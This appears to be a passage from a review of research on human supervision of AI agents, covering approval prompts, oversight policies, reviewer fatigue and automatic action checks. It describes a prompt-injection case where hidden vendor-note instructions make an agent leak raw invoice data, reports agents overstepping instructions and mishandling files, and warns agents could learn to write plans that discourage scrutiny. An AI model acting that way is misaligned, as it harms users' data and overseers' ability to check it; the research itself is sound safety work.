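*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets the user edit the plan before it runs, take over partway through, and approve risky steps. A coordinating program called the Orchestrator writes the plan in plain language and assigns each step to a specialist agent. One agent operates a web browser, another writes code, and another handles files.

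The Orchestrator treats the user as a member of this team. It follows a written description that limits requests to the user to clarification and help when the other agents are stuck. The researchers settled on that wording by trying the system out, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile. Magentic-UI has no equivalent of TurKontrol's calculation, which could compare the value of another vote with its price.

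One of their examples is an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day:

1. The employee types the request, and the Orchestrator drafts a plan.
2. The employee corrects the booking link, clarifies the pick-up spot and accepts the plan.
3. The browser agent starts the booking. The employee wants a different seat, so they take over the agent's browser, choose one and hand control back.
4. The agent calls the employee to enter the payment details and approve the booking.
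5. The employee looks through the agent's recorded actions to check that it booked the right shuttle, then saves the plan for next time.

Meanwhile, the employee can have a second session summarize new research papers. A critic in LLM-Modulo could check the plan against written rules, but only the employee knows which seat they like.

The request for approval in step 4 comes from an *action guard*. Developers label each type of action in advance by whether it is irreversible. Uploading a file always is, so the guard always asks the user. Scrolling never is, so the guard lets it through. Clicking a button might be, so a language model judges each click. It should let the agent open the next page of results without asking, but require the user's approval before the agent presses "pay".

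### Simulated help and real users

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web browsing, reading files and writing code. They used language models to simulate two users. One ran on a stronger model than the agents did, and the other ran on the same model as the agents but had a person's notes on how to solve each task.

| Who helped | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests in each of those tasks |
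|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | – | – |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Simulated user with a person's notes | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The low request rates don't include all the help the agent received. The simulated users also gave feedback on plans before the agent carried them out, and answered the question themselves if the agent produced no answer. The simulated user with notes did so in 18% of tasks, and the notes often contained the right answer. Those tasks could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But real users also get distracted and overlook things.

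Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once. They had to order a Hawaiian pizza, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Nine found the system easy to use, but only five wanted to use it often. Several wanted to approve payments but thought it unnecessary to approve adding items to a shopping cart.

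*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports task results from what appears to be the same study. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find the real one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

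### Finding mistakes in the agent's record

Magentic-UI displays every step with text and screenshots, which participants found long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore made three kinds of summary by hand and asked twelve people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished answers. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps. A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

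| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The participants' explanations are more useful. Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent opened the right website and added up the prices without showing that it read the price for the wrong day.

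The researchers next built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record, and compared it with the ordinary record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
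| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. People who found an error found it faster, though the study is too small to rule out chance.

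The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the new display's green ticks caused it. The ticks marked completed requirements, but they also appeared when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before, so other users might well do worse.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

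A permission prompt that describes only the next action can hide a danger created several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, both the recipient and the file name look fine.

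Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
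| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but it took people twice as long to read. The benefit of spelling out the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, doing so lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had nothing else to do and half the requests were unsafe. Real users are usually busy and see far fewer unsafe requests.

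Users could also set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, and another only on those a model referred to them. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

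The people who wrote their own rules blocked only 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on everything and 54% for those with a model's help. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the extra actions. Their rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but once Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the saving in total time was too small to be reliable.

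It isn't clear why this group approved so much more than the others. Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group, so the groups may have differed from the start. People may also have wanted some of the extra actions. For example, 88% of the people who decided on everything let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

### Measuring the agent and its supervision together

All these results depend on the agent, the task and the way people supervise it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, argue that reliability and cost belong to that combination, so a score for the agent alone can't settle whether a company should use it. They call the rule for when a person reviews, corrects or takes over the work an *oversight policy*. In the simplest kind, the agent finishes a case and the software either accepts the result or sends it to a reviewer. Reliability R and cost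 per case C are then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

C = k_agent + (1 − c) × k_human

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the chance that a reviewed case ends up right. The two k terms are the cost of running the agent and the cost of one review. READY searches for the cheapest policy that reaches a target reliability.

Suppose an agent that processes expense claims is right 80% of the time and costs $1 per claim, while a human review costs $20. Reviewed claims are right 90% of the time. The software flags 30% of claims as doubtful, and the agent is right on 92% of the rest. If people review only the flagged claims, reliability is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 91.4%, and the average cost per claim is $1 + 0.3 × $20 = $7. The table adds a second case, in which reviewers get 96% of unflagged claims right but only 75% of flagged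 claims, because the flagged claims are harder.

| Oversight policy | Cost per claim | Reliability if all claims are equally hard to review | Reliability if flagged claims are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $1 | 80% | 80% |
| Review a random 30% | $7 | 83% | 83% |
| Review the flagged 30% | $7 | 91.4% | 86.9% |
| Review every claim | $21 | 90% | 89.7% |

If all claims are equally hard to review, reviewing every claim costs three times as much as reviewing only the flagged ones and gives slightly worse results, because the reviewers are less accurate than the agent on the claims it handles well. If the flagged claims are harder to review, full review is better by almost three points. A company that needed 85% reliability would review only the flagged claims in both cases, but one that needed 88% would first need to find out how well its reviewers handle the flagged claims.

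Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems and 750 audits of medical records. One audit question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The software sent an audit for review when the agent's stated confidence was below a threshold. The researchers chose each threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

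Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with statistical confidence, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence levels, none of which provided a usable threshold, so people had to review every case.

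No clinician reviewed cases in this test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, so none of these policies could exceed 90% reliability. GPT-5.4's policy would miss the target if reviewers got fewer than 80.5% of cases right, while Sonnet 5's would still meet it at 68%.

Reviewers may also get worse as the number of reviews grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The test used 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed rate of tiring,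 but it illustrates how a company that sends more work to its reviewers could end up less safe.

### Whether supervision wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging a rapid stream of plans, commands and explanations. Few people can keep that up, so users start approving out of habit, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's skills in practice. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine becomes more capable.

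Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success when training agents, they also reward them for approvals from tired users. Agents could then learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage scrutiny.

Their remedies include having users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, giving them breaks, and making sure they regularly do the job without AI. They would also plant known errors to test whether users are paying attention, much as Yin and colleagues proposed for annotators. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

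There is good evidence that people approve agents' actions carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the actions it asks to take. Most of these actions are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

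About 17% of testers refused the command early in a session, and about 5% refused it after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but most testers approved the command even early on. Perhaps they didn't read the prompts or didn't understand them. They were also working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

Incident reports show the same two problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of approval prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script does.

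The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early findings such as those from a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

The paper answers three objections. It argues that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. It accepts that better tools would help but argues that they can't cure tiredness. It also expresses doubt that training will make agents reliable enough to need no supervision.

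People are bad at approving one action after another, so a better approach is to give that job to software. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making this the default in Claude Code, where a model checks each potentially risky action and blocks it if it seems dangerous. The model blocked 89% of the planted commands in the test. The testers caught six that it had missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

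People can then supervise in other ways. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's analysis, republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this as a sign that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". Mitchell and colleagues might not object to much of this, since their remedies include automatic checks and fewer, better-chosen requests for approval.

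Anthropic sells the product, and some of its evidence is weaker than the planted-command test. Among real sessions that its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

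For this reason, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Those are the cases Bainbridge worried about, and people who leave routine checks to software will get less practice at judging them. Reviewing plans may not be enough practice. A 39% rejection rate suggests that people read the plans, but they may be rejecting them over taste. Magentic-UI's users mostly edited plans to add their own preferences, and many of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.
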